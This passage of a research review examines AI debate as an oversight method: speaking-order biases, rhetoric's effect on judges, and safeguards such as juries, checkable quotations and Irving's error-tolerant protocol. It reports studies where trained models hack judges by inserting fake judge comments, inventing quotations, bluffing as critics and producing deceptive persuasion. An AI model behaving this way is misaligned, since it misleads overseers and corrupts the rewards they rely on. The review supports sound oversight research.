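Speaking order seemed to matter more than any of the manipulations. Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41 percent when it spoke second. In the plain debates the gap was wider, at 75 and 32 percent.

In the study by Liu and colleagues, the true side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, and the order never changed within a story. They regard this as balanced, but the results would look the same if the stories where the true side spoke first made for easier debates. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72 and 66 percent in those stories and 51 and 29 percent in the others. The p-value for the order effect is below 0.001, but with only four stories, the effect is less certain than that suggests.

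Two facts suggest that order played some part. First, the researchers took the stories from a website where readers vote on who is guilty, and each pair included one story with an obvious culprit and one with a closer vote, so the stories in the first pair were not clearly easier, though the debates showed judges only selected facts. Second, the six AI models judged the same four plain debates and chose the second speaker in 15 of 24 verdicts, while people mostly chose the first. If the first speakers had had better cases, the models should have tended to choose them too.

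The models' slight preference for the second speaker matches an earlier result. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) compared two debate formats on 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. In simultaneous debate, both sides write each round without seeing what the other is writing. In sequential debate, the second debater reads the first one's speech before replying, and also has the last word. With Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge, the second debater in sequential debates won significantly more than half the time in five of six pairings of models.

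A debater who reads the other speech first can write a better reply, so this advantage may partly come from substance. In the detective debates, each speaker wrote from a fixed summary, so the second speaker had the last word but couldn't tailor a reply. Speaking second may help much less under those conditions, which could help explain why the two results are opposite.

The result in sequential debates may also come mostly from how positions were assigned, rather than from speaking order. The first debater chose which position to defend after reading a description of a judge whose views conflicted with its own, and the second debater got the other position. First debaters often switched to the position they thought this judge would like, but the real judge had no such views and had instructions to be objective. Carro and colleagues also found that models argue less persuasively against their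 own beliefs, so first debaters may have lost because they chose the position they were worse at defending.

Studies of other debates also disagree about which position helps:

- *Debatrix* (2024) reports that GPT-4, judging competition debates between four teams, always chose one of the two teams that spoke later, and usually the very last. The researchers suspect that the last speaker looks stronger because nobody can refute it.
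- Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo and human judges had a similar bias towards one position in the transcript. Their debaters wrote simultaneously, so the last word cannot explain it.
- Kenton and colleagues found that switching between simultaneous and sequential turns made little difference to accuracy. Their AI judges favoured one answer position more strongly in debate than in other protocols.

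Labels can matter as well as timing. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 favored sides with certain labels, such as the letter B. In the detective debates, the first speaker was always "Side A", so some judges may have responded to the letter.

Speaking first seems to help more when the debaters themselves decide the answer. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) had two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model discuss multiple-choice questions for four rounds and then vote. When the stronger model spoke after the weaker ones, it had less influence and the group's accuracy fell. Unlike debaters with assigned sides, later speakers in such a group can adopt what they have just read. The effect may fade over a longer exchange. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), the first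 speaker's politics affected the views all the agents expressed early on, but made little difference by their closing remarks.

These results suggest that speaking order can affect a verdict, and that which speaker benefits depends on the judge and on what each debater can see before writing. They do not support a general rule that the first or the last speaker wins.

### How accuracy can rise while rhetoric still works

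Several experiments found that debate can make judges more accurate. The evidence a debate reveals moves verdicts towards the truth, but rhetoric can still sway judges towards whichever side uses it.

Suppose that *m* measures how strongly the evidence in a debate favours the right answer, and *r* measures the pull of one side's rhetoric. With Φ again as the cumulative normal distribution:

Chance of a correct verdict = Φ(m + r) if the right side uses the rhetoric, or Φ(m − r) if the wrong side does

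When the evidence doesn't help the judge (*m* = 0), a pull of about 0.22 gives the manipulated side 59 percent of the verdicts, the same share as in the detective debates. The table shows the effect of the same pull on judges who learn more from the debate. Accuracy of 70 percent is about what human judges reached in the debates about COVID-19, and 88 percent is what they reached in Khan's debates about stories.

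| Accuracy without rhetoric | Right side uses it | Wrong side uses it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59% | 41% | 50% |
| 70% | 77% | 62% | 70% |
| 88% | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Better evidence raises accuracy whichever side uses rhetoric, and it leaves fewer verdicts that rhetoric can change. But even in the last row, moving the rhetoric from the correct side to the wrong one changes 9 verdicts in 100. As in the earlier comparison of two judges, this effect barely shows up in the average. If only the wrong side used rhetoric, accuracy would fall from 88 to 83 percent.

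The calculation assumes that rhetoric sways judges equally however good the evidence is. Judges who can verify quotations might learn to ignore rhetoric, and its effect would then shrink faster than the table shows. Nobody has repeated the manipulations in debates with verified quotations.

Replies can change a judge's verdicts while barely changing its average accuracy, as Elasky and colleagues found with one pair of models working on programming problems. The judge was wrong 22.4 percent of the time with replies and 22.6 percent without. But replies increased the share of cases in which it approved an incorrect solution from 11.1 to 14.9 percent, and reduced the share in which it rejected a correct one from 11.4 to 7.5 percent. They made the judge more favourable to the AI defending the solution. The replies differed in content as well as style, so rhetoric may not have caused the shift.

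The judge's prior knowledge may also affect how much the truth helps a debater. In experiments with a single persuader, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that when listeners had little initial confidence, AI models were equally persuasive arguing for true and false claims. Arguing for a false claim was less effective only when listeners were already confident of the truth and could converse with the AI. An overseer judging work beyond their own expertise would more often be like the unsure listeners. A debate then has to supply the knowledge the judge lacks, and the detective debates apparently supplied too little.

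In every row of the table, rhetoric raises the chance of winning for whichever side uses it. A debater rewarded for winning therefore has a reason to use rhetoric even when its answer is right, regardless of the effect on average accuracy.

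## What happens when models are trained to win the judge over?

Human persuaders improve slowly, even with good coaching. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) coached 43 elite competitive debaters who had tried to change people's minds about British policy in text chats. Over two four-hour sessions, the debaters could see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person and what an AI would have written in their place. When they tried again, they shifted opinions by 1.0 percentage point more than before, a gain that was not statistically significant.

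An AI model in training gets far more feedback than a founder rehearsing a pitch. In an experiment from *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026), a model took part in 512 debates at every training step. A run of 100 steps therefore included about 51,000 debates and cost an estimated $250.

### How the training loop works

The details vary, but a typical loop has five steps:

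1. The model receives a task and writes several answers, for example eight.
2. The judge scores each answer.
3. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score.
4. It adjusts the model so that answers with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely.
5. The adjusted model receives a new task, and the process repeats.

The truth affects this loop only through the judge's scores. Even if the judge only slightly prefers an assured tone, the effect can build up over many rounds. Suppose a model uses an assured tone in 10 percent of its answers, and each round multiplies the odds of that tone by 1.05. The share will be 15 percent after 10 rounds, 56 percent after 50 and 94 percent after 100. Such a slight preference would hardly matter to a founder who pitches only a few times.

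A model is reward hacking when it earns high scores without doing what the scores are supposed to measure. Judge hacking is reward hacking that exploits a judge's errors.

Testing a judge before training may not reveal the problem, because training changes the answers the judge sees. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared small AI judges that reasoned before scoring with others that scored immediately. The two kinds performed similarly on a fixed set of answers but had very different effects in training. Models trained against the judges that scored immediately soon got higher and higher scores from them, while their scores from a stronger judge fell. Models trained against the reasoning judges also scored well with the stronger judge, but by deceiving it.

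### People who approved more wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found early evidence that training can have this effect on human judges. They distinguished between whether an answer is correct, whether a person approves it, and what score it gets in training. In RLHF, that score usually comes from a model that predicts people's preferences. If that model shares people's weaknesses, an AI that learns to exploit them may fool people too.

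The researchers trained small language models on two tasks. In the first, the model answered a two-choice question about a long story and argued for its answer. One automatic judge imitated people's verdicts on such arguments, and another imitated general preferences from Chatbot Arena. In the second task, the model wrote programs and earned a reward if they passed the two simplest available tests. This was a reasonable stand-in for human evaluation, since the evaluators in a pilot wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

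Human evaluators then checked answers to 250 questions per task from the models before and after training. For the stories, 35 freelancers had three minutes per answer and could consult the text. For the programs, 10 students had ten minutes and could run the code.

| Task and training judge | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved | Evaluators' error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
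| Stories, general | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed, so better answers do not explain the extra approval. Carelessness does not explain it either, since the evaluators used the full three minutes on the stories both times and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

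Delivery was only part of the reason. The trained models argued more consistently and wrote programs that were harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own simple tests. But the story model also invented quotations and statistics, which evaluators found more convincing than the ones it had invented before training.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found serious flaws in the story experiments. The code cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The automatic judges did not see the story. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

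Chandna and colleagues repeated the version with the general judge, but used full stories and a newer model, and made a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they used the newer model with the shortened stories, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall, so the choice of model seems to have mattered too. They did not repeat the human evaluation.

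Wen's team replied in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* They argued that hiding the story from the judge was realistic because people often lack time to check a long source. That is a fair model of scalable oversight. Cutting the story for the model as well is harder to defend, because an AI that people struggle to check would normally know more than they do.

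The programming result is less affected. The study's code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions there, but the critics said they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect.

Later experiments have found similar side effects with other audiences. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of replies with a perfect rating to more than 80 percent. On a benchmark about selling products, it also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3 percent increase in sales came with 14.0 percent more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9 percent gain in votes came with 22.3 percent more disinformation, even when the models were told to be truthful. Real customers and voters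 might react differently.

### More persuasive and less accurate

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured this trade-off with real people in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025). They had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them. The researchers then used AI, validated against professional fact-checkers, to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

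To make some of the models more persuasive, researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's mind most. For open models, this moved opinions by an extra 2.3 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

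The trade-off was larger between two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained differently. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Because OpenAI has not published what it changed, this comparison can't show that training for persuasion caused the drop.

The number of checkable claims a model made predicted its persuasiveness much better than false claims did. Making things up does not seem to have helped, since one model that the researchers told to do so became less accurate but no more persuasive. However, models that made more claims also tended to get a larger share of them wrong. In the most persuasive set-ups, the AI made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7 percent were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0 percent across all set-ups. That is roughly 6.6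 inaccurate claims per conversation rather than 0.9.

Listeners in the 2026 experiments were poor at noticing such errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. The AI also wrote longer messages, averaging 294 words compared with 54 for the elite debaters. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

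Claims persuade partly through their content, not just their presentation, but listeners who can't tell true claims from false ones may also be swayed by how many there are. In these conversations, nobody was there to point out the errors. A debate would provide an opponent who could, but that opponent could also make many dubious claims.

### Training with a critic

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an opponent can prevent judge hacking during training. Several members of the Google DeepMind team also worked on the 2024 comparison of debate and consultancy, which used debaters without this kind of training.

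A *generator* writes a solution to a hard maths problem. A *critic* reads it and writes a short critique. A weaker AI judge reads both and decides whether the generator's final answer is correct. The judge votes eight times, and the generator's reward is the share of votes in its favour. If six votes favour the generator, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25.

A single model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays both roles and learns from both. Training never changes the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67 percent of the test problems by itself. The generator started slightly below that level but soon passed it. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

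For comparison, they trained a generator without a critic, using the same judge. They tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP count the correct and incorrect solutions that the judge approves, and TN and FN count the incorrect and correct solutions it rejects. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge approves 60 of those and 10 of the incorrect ones. Its MCC is 0.52. If the generator then becomes more convincing but no more accurate, the judge might approve 68 correct solutions and 25 incorrect ones. The generator's average reward rises from 0.70 to 0.93, while the judge's MCC falls to 0.25.

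In training without a critic, the reward kept rising while the judge became less reliable, and the generator's accuracy peaked and then fell. The generator learned to use authoritative language, declare problems flawed and insert comments written as if by the judge or the critic. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained these fake comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

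These tricks may spread easily because they work on almost any question, whereas a mathematical method may solve only one kind of problem. When the generator was trained on a fifth of the data, its ability to win over the judge carried over to new problems better than its mathematical skill did.

With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The generator reached a higher peak accuracy and stayed near it:

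| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers used as the reward | 77.3% |

The critic therefore closed about 45 percent of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the stable accuracy more important than the two extra points. Without an answer key, a developer would not know when accuracy had peaked and could easily train for too long.

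The evidence for the higher peak is weaker than the reported 99.87 percent probability suggests. Kenton's team acknowledges that this figure is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. Debate training used a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the generator's solutions. This gentler training could have caused some of the delay in judge hacking.

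### Critics that win through length

Debate training worked only after the researchers limited the critic's length. In preliminary runs without a limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the judge's preference for longer text, although newer LLM judges tend to mark down padding in comparisons that involve no training. When the critic wins regardless of the solution, the generator's reward barely depends on whether its answer is right. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post with the same title as the paper that accuracy collapsed in the runs without a limit.

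The main experiments used limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew with each extra word. The critic could still reason privately at greater length. Accuracy followed a similar pattern under all three limits, but a short critique may not have room to explain a subtle error, and the researchers did not measure how many valid objections the limits prevented. At 150 words, the critic used more bold text and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the debate, although the generator's accuracy remained stable.

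The reward also overrode the critics' instructions. Critics were instructed in one prompt to act as honest brokers and confirm correct solutions, and in another to make the strongest case against every solution. After training, they behaved the same way under both prompts. They pointed out real gaps but also quibbled about the wording of problems, and they rarely conceded.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that a dishonest critic can be acceptable because a developer would keep only the generator's first answer after training. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. This argument doesn't cover debates that people use to check an AI's work after training, where a critic that has learned to bluff could mislead the judge directly.

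The researchers also partly tested the premise that lies are harder to defend than to refute. A critic learned to label solutions as correct or incorrect reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the true verdict. This suggests that the critic could identify the correct verdict more easily than it could persuade this judge to accept it.

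Another experiment weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its assessment to fewer than 50 words. The critic then easily swayed the judge by making up quotations or falsely claiming that the generator had misread the problem. Giving the generator a rebuttal made the judge more reliable and brought accuracy almost back to its level with the ordinary judge. Rebuttals had made little difference in Elasky and colleagues' untrained debates, but they helped here even though the generator also resorted to capital letters and accusations.

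### When the critic fools the judge

Wells and colleagues used a similar design, but their critics learned to exploit the judge. The critics attacked every solution in harsh, emotive language, whether or not it contained an error. In four-turn debates, some critics first agreed that the solution seemed correct, then called it wrong in the final turn, when the generator could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

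Even so, the generator became more accurate. With the weaker of two judges, it did better than a generator trained without a critic, though not as well as one trained on the correct answers. This is possible because training compares solutions with each other. If the judge approves 20 percent of correct solutions and 5 percent of incorrect ones, correct solutions still score above average. The generator stops learning only when correct and incorrect solutions are equally likely to fail.

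The two experiments differed in several ways:

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Hard enough to leave room for improvement | Easier, and largely within the model's ability |
| Debaters | Similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or the same model as the debaters |
| Limit on critiques | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens, or several hundred words |
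| Main training runs | Four with a critic, three without | One random seed |

Kenton and colleagues emphasise the difficulty of the problems. They think Wells's team had to restrict its model's reasoning because the model could already solve most of the problems and spot most of the errors. The length of the critics' output may matter at least as much as difficulty, since the DeepMind critics also came to dominate when their output had no limit. Wells and colleagues blame the lack of any reward for honesty and the critic's advantage in speaking last. Speaking last can't be the whole explanation, because the critic also spoke last in the main DeepMind experiment.

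There are too many differences to tell which one decided the outcome. Wells's team also calls its results preliminary and notes that it worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for the comparison without a critic.

It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, imitated training by generating up to 20 answers to each of 10 programming questions and selecting those that did best with the judge. Without a critic, selecting from more answers led to more wins but lower accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect, and optimising the critic as well brought no significant gain. In preliminary runs at DeepMind, however, critics that stayed fixed while the generator trained worked no better than no critic. Choosing the best of 20 answers optimises for the judge's approval much less than a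 long training run does, so a fixed critic might be enough for the first but not the second.

### Why mathematics is a favourable test

Both training experiments used mathematics, where an answer key can expose judge hacking. In the DeepMind runs without a critic, the reward kept rising after accuracy started to fall. A developer training a model to write research plans would see the reward rise but have no simple way to measure the fall in quality.

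Mathematics also lets the judge check a disputed calculation by redoing it. Kenton and colleagues expect plausible arguments to be much harder to tell from sound ones in subjective tasks. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest studying such tasks with a more powerful AI judge in place of the answer key. That judge would need testing too, because the models that Liu, Yu and colleagues trained against small judges also deceived a stronger one.

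## Which safeguards reduce the pull of presentation?

The best-tested safeguard is to give judges evidence they can check, such as verified quotations. Juries can correct mistakes that their members don't share, and swapping the speaking order cancels out a preference for one position. Most other remedies are still only proposals for debate:

| Safeguard | What it targets | Status in AI debate |
|---|---|---|
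| Structured scoring | Overall impressions | Proposed |
| Swapping the order | Position | In routine use |
| Neutral rewriting | Tone, jargon and confidence | Proposed |
| Statistical correction | Length and formatting | In use for chatbot rankings only |
| Checkable quotations | Unsupported assertions | Tested |
| Random checks with known error rates | Persuasive explanations | Simulated with a single AI arguing |
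| Juries | Individual judges' errors | Tested on a small scale |
| Irving's error-tolerant protocol | Errors shared by all judges | Proposed |

Hiding the debaters' names adds little, because two copies of one model are already anonymous.

### Structured scoring

When a judge gives a single overall verdict, fluent prose can influence all of it. With structured scoring, the judge instead answers questions chosen in advance, and a fixed rule combines the answers. In a debate about supersonic flight, the questions might be whether each side named a real aircraft and whether it answered the other side's main point, with no points given for fluency.

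Reformers have suggested checklists and simple mechanical rules for other expert decisions, including medical diagnosis. Liu and colleagues mention checklists, explicit criteria and training as proposed remedies for trained judges' biases, but did not test any of these remedies.

Asking a judge separate questions doesn't help much if the judge answers all of them from the same general impression, and peer review gives some reason to think this happens. A famous author's name improved reviewers' ratings even of a paper's figures and tables, and padding a conference review raised its scores for completeness. "Is this quotation accurate?" should be harder to influence than "Is this argument thorough?", because the judge can look up the answer.

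Stricter instructions may not be enough for AI judges either. A stricter prompt made AI reviewers of research papers less generous but did not consistently make them less sensitive to rhetoric. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, recommends testing whether a judge uses a critique to verify the answer or just trusts the critic. A score sheet could require the judge to record how it checked each disputed claim.

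Judging with a score sheet takes time, and a decisive point that fits none of its questions would earn no credit. A model trained to score well on the sheet could also learn to satisfy the questions without being right.

### Swapping the order

Researchers can cancel out an advantage of position by presenting each debate in both orders. Carro and colleagues had their debaters write simultaneously, then made a second version of each debate with the two sides' arguments swapped in every round. When panels of AI judges discussed a debate, the researchers also reversed the order of the judges' contributions between the first and second rounds.

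Running each debate twice, with the speaking order swapped, balances the effect of order across an experiment but doesn't improve the individual verdicts. A judge who always picks the first speaker will be right in one version and wrong in the other. A developer can discard these split verdicts, but many of the discarded cases will be the difficult ones where supervision matters most.

How often a judge changes its verdict after a position swap can indicate how accurate it is. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found a correlation of −0.96 between this rate and accuracy among eight AI judges, though on only one dataset. But a judge can be consistent and wrong, for instance if it prefers jargon regardless of position.

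Judging each debate with the debaters in both orders takes twice as many judgments. A human judge would remember the first version, so a different person has to judge the second. If the debaters speak in turn, the second speech responds to the first, so researchers have to generate a new debate instead of rearranging the old one.

### Rewriting both sides in one style

Another model could rewrite both sides' speeches in the same plain tone before the judge reads them. In the earlier worked example, making both sides equally polished raised the judge's accuracy from 67 to 75 percent when polish was unrelated to quality.

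In the detective debates by Liu and colleagues, a faithful rewriter could remove the jargon, but it would have to keep the extra reason given in the long-winded speeches and the faulty reasoning in the fallacious ones.

Rewriting can also distort the debate. If the rewriter changes "may have" to "had", it strengthens the claim. If it repairs a weak argument, the judge credits a debater with reasoning the debater never gave.

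Some style cues may be worth keeping. *Cognitive Science*, a list of research questions from the UK government's AI Security Institute, notes that non-experts can judge an expert's trustworthiness from tone, confidence or crispness. It asks whether AI models give similar signals. If they do, rewriting arguments in a neutral style would remove useful information.

Researchers could test the idea by rewriting the manipulated detective debates and measuring whether the 8.6-point shift towards the manipulated side shrinks. They would also need to check that rewriting plain debates doesn't make judges less accurate.

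### Correcting for length and formatting

Chatbot Arena adjusts its rankings by estimating how much length and formatting affect people's votes, then removing that effect. If every extra 100 words multiplied an answer's odds of winning by 1.5, a model whose answers were always 200 words longer than its rival's, but no better, would have odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, or a 69 percent chance of winning. If it did win 69 percent of the time, the correction would give the two models the same rating.

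Correcting scores for length takes away credit that a model earned if the extra words contain a second piece of evidence. The AI judges of 2026 tend to penalise padding, so a correction designed for judges who reward length would make their bias worse. A model in training could also learn to win over the judge with a feature that the correction doesn't measure, such as an assured tone.

Word limits are simpler, and they helped when researchers trained models with a critic. Kenton and colleagues think that models trained through debate will exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict what the debaters can do, but they would prefer protocols or stronger judges that allow fuller discussion.

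### Evidence the judge can check

Verified quotations make it harder to win by assertion alone, and they helped judges in Khan's debates about stories. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, critics helped the judges who did their own checking. Both methods require something to check, such as a text or a program.

Long arguments are harder to check. In recursive debate, one side keeps splitting a disputed claim into smaller ones, as Alice did when counting primes, until the debaters reach something the judge can settle. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes a weakness called the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater can split an easy question into claims so difficult that the opponent can't find the false one, even if the opponent knows there is one.

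In one proposed protocol, the opponent estimates how likely each smaller claim is to be true and doesn't have to find the flaw. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proposes another, in which the opponent needs to understand the argument only well enough to pick out claims that the result depends on. Both results are theoretical, and UK AISI lists the first as untested in practice.

Debaters can also win by using an ambiguous word and later changing its meaning. Barnes and Christiano (2020) saw this in experiments with people and proposed cross-examination as a remedy. One debater questions a saved copy of the other from an earlier point in the debate. The copy doesn't know what has happened since, so it can't adjust its definition of, say, "regular passenger service" to suit the later argument. UK AISI wants researchers to test this with human debaters, but people can't return to an earlier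 state of mind.

### Checks with known error rates

Even if every check is sound, a judge has to decide how many are enough. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) analyse a person reviewing a claim from a single AI. The person accepts the claim only after it has passed enough checks, however convincing the explanation sounds.

In the main example, an AI claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as no speaker having two sessions at once, then checks one at random against the original records. If the list has ten requirements and the schedule breaks at least one, a correct check has at least a one in ten chance of exposing the problem, however well the AI explains itself.

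The organiser may also misread the records. Let *d* be the smallest chance that a correct check exposes a false claim, and *c* the smallest chance that the person carries out the check correctly. Then:

Chance that a false claim passes one check ≤ 1 − c × d

Chance that it passes *n* checks ≤ (1 − c × d)ⁿ

The reviewer continues until the second figure falls below a chosen limit, such as 5 percent, and rejects the claim if any check fails. But a mistake can also cause the reviewer to reject a true claim. If the AI always supplies the right records, a true claim passes all the checks with a probability of at least cⁿ. The following table assumes that the person carries out 98 percent of checks correctly:

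| Claim | Chance that a correct check exposes an error | Checks needed | Chance that a true claim passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule with ten requirements | At least 10% | 30 | At least 55% |
| Product of two matrices | At least 50% | 5 | At least 90% |

Random checks are a bad choice for the schedule, because the organiser could go through the whole list in ten checks. They are much more useful for testing whether the matrix *C* is the product of *A* and *B*. The reviewer picks a random column of zeros and ones, *x*, and compares *A(Bx)* with *Cx*. This takes far less work than multiplying the matrices, and a wrong *C* fails the test at least half the time.

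Reviewers may also want to follow up on suspicious answers. Zhang and colleagues allow this if each round has a fixed chance of using a random check instead. If that chance is one half, the guaranteed value of *d* halves, so the reviewer needs more rounds.

Presentation can still affect *c*, because the guarantee requires the reviewer to be reliable whatever the AI has just written. If confident or confusing prose makes the reviewer misread the records more often, *c* has to be low enough to allow for that, and nobody has measured how low.

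Zhang and colleagues take *c* and *d* as given, so anyone applying their method has to justify the values they use. That is feasible for schedules and matrices, but it is unclear how anyone would calculate the chance that a question exposes a flaw in a plan for safety research. In their simulations, a second AI replaced the human reviewer. The answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models.

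### When juries help

The Condorcet jury theorem explains why several judges might do better than one. If the judges' errors are independent, a majority vote becomes more accurate as judges are added when each is right more than half the time, and less accurate when each is right less than half the time.

The first column of results in this table assumes that jurors are right 60 percent of the time and make independent errors. In the second, they are still right 60 percent of the time on average, but they share a weakness. They are right 70 percent of the time in two thirds of debates and only 40 percent in the rest, where a misleading cue sways most of them. In the last column, the debaters have learned to use that cue in every debate:

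| Jurors | Independent errors | Misleading cue in a third of debates | Misleading cue in every debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 64% | 35% |
| 15 | 79% | 70% | 21% |
| 101 | 98% | 67% | 2% |

When the cue appears in a third of debates, a jury of 101 does slightly worse than a jury of 15, because the majority of a large jury almost never votes against the cue by chance.

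AI judges share many errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.206 between the errors of ten AI judges. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5

Panels of AI judges still shared some errors when their members used different model families, prompts or training seeds. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three small models was right 89.61 percent of the time and cost three times as much as the best single judge, which was right 89.55 percent of the time. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the best single judge beat the panel, because the weaker judges made similar mistakes and outvoted that judge. These experiments tested AI judges as graders, not as judges of debates.

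Human judges may benefit more from judging in groups. *Judicial error by groups and individuals* found that teams of three made fewer errors than individuals when weighing evidence in criminal cases, and that not every case needed discussion. Voting also helped the human panels that read AI debates in the study by Carro and colleagues.

A developer could also keep only the verdicts that judges feel sure about. Among people who read debates in that study, 61 percent of all verdicts were correct, compared with 75 percent of verdicts given with at least 85 out of 100 confidence. But only 28 percent of verdicts reached that level. Confidence could also mislead when debaters use rhetoric, because more confident judges of the detective debates were somewhat more likely to have chosen the manipulated side.

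### Debaters who look for blind spots

Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at UK AISI, argues that debaters can steer a debate towards questions that the judge gets wrong. In the abstract of the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) proposes human juries as a partial remedy. Juries help when jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but they can amplify a shared bias, as in the table's last column.

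According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that systematic errors by the judge could let a dishonest debater win, and argues on theoretical grounds that diverse juries might reduce this risk.

Recursive debate increases the risk because it gives a debater many claims to choose from. Suppose a judge is wrong about 1 percent of claims. If a dishonest debater can choose among 200 unrelated claims, there is an 87 percent chance that the judge is wrong about at least one of them (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). A single error may be enough to support a false conclusion. A jury reduces this risk only if its members make different mistakes.

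Average accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a jury is safe. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris's team considers it crucial to know how well juries do on the worst claims a debater could steer them towards. Carro's experiment can't measure this, because the researchers assigned each debater a statement to defend. Voudouris and colleagues also leave open how to choose jurors, whether to weight votes by confidence, whether jurors should discuss the case, and whether to combine people with AI.

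### Irving's protocol for systematic error

A larger jury can't correct a mistake that everyone makes. The debate safety case Irving co-wrote lists good human input as one of its conditions. In a 2025 post for UK AISI, Irving suggested how debate might work when some of that input is wrong.

The proposal treats a complete argument as a huge tree of reasoning that ends in many small questions for people. Answering them all would cost too much, so the debate follows only part of the tree. It works as follows:

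1. The developer assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, called ε (epsilon), without knowing which ones.
2. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her.
3. Before they begin, Bob chooses a rule that marks some questions as ones people may get wrong. It can mark no more than the fraction ε.
4. If the debate reaches a marked question, Bob can replace the human answer with any answer he likes.
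5. Alice wins only if her argument survives these changes.

If Alice's statement is false and the underlying reasoning is sound, she can win only through questions that people get wrong. Bob can mark those questions and correct the answers. This works whether the mistakes came from jargon, a confident tone or an honest misunderstanding.

The drawback is that a true statement can lose if its support is fragile. Suppose there are 100 equally likely questions and Bob can mark two. Alice says that a bridge is safe. If her whole case depends on people's assessment of one inspection report, Bob can reverse that assessment and win. But if she has three independent lines of evidence, each sufficient alone, Bob can't remove them all. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that would survive any errors within the limit. Irving is less sure what happens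 when their ability is limited.

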